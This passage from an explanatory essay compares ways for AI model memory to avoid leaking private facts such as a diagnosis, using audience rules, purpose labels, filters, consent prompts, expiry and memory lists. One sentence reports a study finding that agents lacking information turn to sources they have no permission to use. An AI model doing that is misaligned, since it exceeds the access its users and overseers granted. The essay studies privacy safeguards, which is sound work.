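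Suppose the client joins the chat about dinner. The user mentioned the blood pressure when alone with the assistant, so the software leaves it out, regardless of how the model would have used it. It also leaves out the diet, unless the client was there when it came up. Liu accepts this overblocking because letting software guess what else the client already knows would bring back the risk of a leak.

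No forbidden fact entered the window in any of Liu's 79 invented scenarios. That follows from the rule, so the result shows that the software applied the rule correctly, not that the rule suits every situation. In the original booking, for example, the user is alone with the assistant, so all four facts may enter the window, and the rule doesn't check the email the assistant then writes. A designer could count the client as present whenever the assistant writes to them, but that would again exclude the diet.

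The rule also works only if the software can check each fact separately. Liu's system lets only the owner see summaries that mix facts from different audiences. A memory summary like ChatGPT's would raise the same problem, since software can't easily remove the divorce from a paragraph that also mentions the user's job.

Existing systems mostly separate one person's memories from another's. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one user's account, while Mem0 keeps everyone's memories in the same storage and filters them by user. A user who wants to keep work apart from the rest of their life can use a separate work account or ChatGPT's project-only memory. In a work project, the assistant would then have no record of the divorce or the diagnosis, but it would also have no record of the diet until the user mentioned it there.

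Labelling each fact by purpose could divide a store more finely. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to "Hippocratic databases", which attach a purpose and the person's consent to each piece of data and check both whenever a program tries to read it. With such labels, an assistant booking dinner could load only the facts marked for meals. Someone or something still has to assign the labels, and the right one isn't always clear. A low-salt diet, for example, could reasonably count as a meal preference or as health information.

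A separate program can also judge each request. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, which uses a filter to give the main assistant only the user data its task requires. If the filter runs before the assistant opens the restaurant's page, nothing on that page can influence which data the filter chooses. In *MINIM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a filter that runs on the user's device and scores each item for how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it. They tested it on web page contents, not memories, but the same two scores would separate the diet from the diagnosis fairly well.

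These filters also make mistakes, because it is often unclear which data a request in ordinary language requires. But withholding information may harm answers less as models improve. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) found that prompts could reveal less private information without making the answers worse, and that this was easier with more capable models.

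Withholding context carries another risk when an assistant acts for the user. *GapLeak* (2026) found that agents short of information may turn to sources they have no permission to use, so the software has to block those sources as well as leave them out of the context window.

### Asking the user

The assistant could also ask, "Shall I look for vegetarian options, and do you want me to mention low-salt food?" The user has information that no filter has, such as whether the client is an old friend. Huang and colleagues recommend that the assistant explain the risk and ask the user before sending any message that could reveal a sensitive fact.

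If the main model has to read the diagnosis to ask the user about it, the diagnosis is already in its context window when it opens the restaurant's page. The software could instead ask the user directly and pass the model only what the user approves. Or the assistant could use no memory and ask, "Any dietary requirements?" This takes the user a few seconds and reveals nothing from memory, though it wouldn't help someone who doesn't know that a food interacts with their medication.

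Too many questions would lead to consent fatigue, where people approve requests without reading them, as many do with cookie notices. No published study seems to have measured how quickly this happens with an assistant's memory. References to the past were rare in the diary experiment, so an assistant that asked only when one came up would interrupt far less than one that asked about every fact that might be useful. Remembering the answers would help, but permission to tell a restaurant about a user's diet doesn't cover telling the user's client.

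### Leaving facts out and letting them expire

Excluding whole categories, as FENCE does, needs no judgement at the time of the request. Neither the model nor an attacker can retrieve a diagnosis that the assistant never stored. But the assistant also can't use that diagnosis to warn the user about a food that is bad for their blood pressure.

The exclusion has to cover more than the name of the condition. In the guessing test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol was told not to overshare. When its memories were detailed records, the first guess at the sensitive fact was still right 21 per cent of the time, after correction for lucky guesses. Removing the name of the condition or other sensitive fact from the records made almost no difference, because details such as insulin supplies remained. When the memories were instead plain statements such as "The person has type 1 diabetes", the rate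 was 14 per cent. Detailed records give a model more ideas for helpful requests, and each request is a clue to the sensitive fact.

Expiry dates suit facts that are likely to change. A note about the divorce might last six months, while one about the diet could stay until the user corrects it. A single time limit for everything would delete old facts that still matter. Expiry dates also wouldn't help with a private fact in the week after the user shared it.

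*Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) compared six ways for an agent to forget, including deleting the oldest memories, deleting the least recently used, and summarizing related ones. Each memory had a recorded source and a sensitivity score, so the software could discard private details sooner. A combination of methods did best over 300 simulated runs, with about 0.91 out of 1 on a score that weighed coherence, completed goals, recall, privacy and cost. The ranking depends on the weight given to each, and no real users took part.

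### Showing which memories were used

A list of the memories behind an answer lets the user notice a mistake and delete or correct its source, though it doesn't reduce what the assistant loads. The simplest way to produce the list is to ask the model for it. A test prompt in *MemFail* (2026) instructs the model to restate every memory it used, or to say that it used none. The model may get this wrong, especially if a memory affected its tone or which restaurant it recommended without being mentioned in the answer.

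Software can keep a more reliable record. Liu's system saves an exact copy of what entered the context window, along with the source of each fact. The keyword search by Li and colleagues leaves saved notes that the user could check against the original messages. These records show what the model was given, but not which facts changed its answer.

In the dinner example, when the assistant shows which details it used matters more than whether the list is complete. If it shows "Used: vegetarian, high blood pressure" beside a draft email, the user can remove the blood pressure detail before the client sees it. If the list appears only after the email is sent, the user can see what the client was told but can't remove it.
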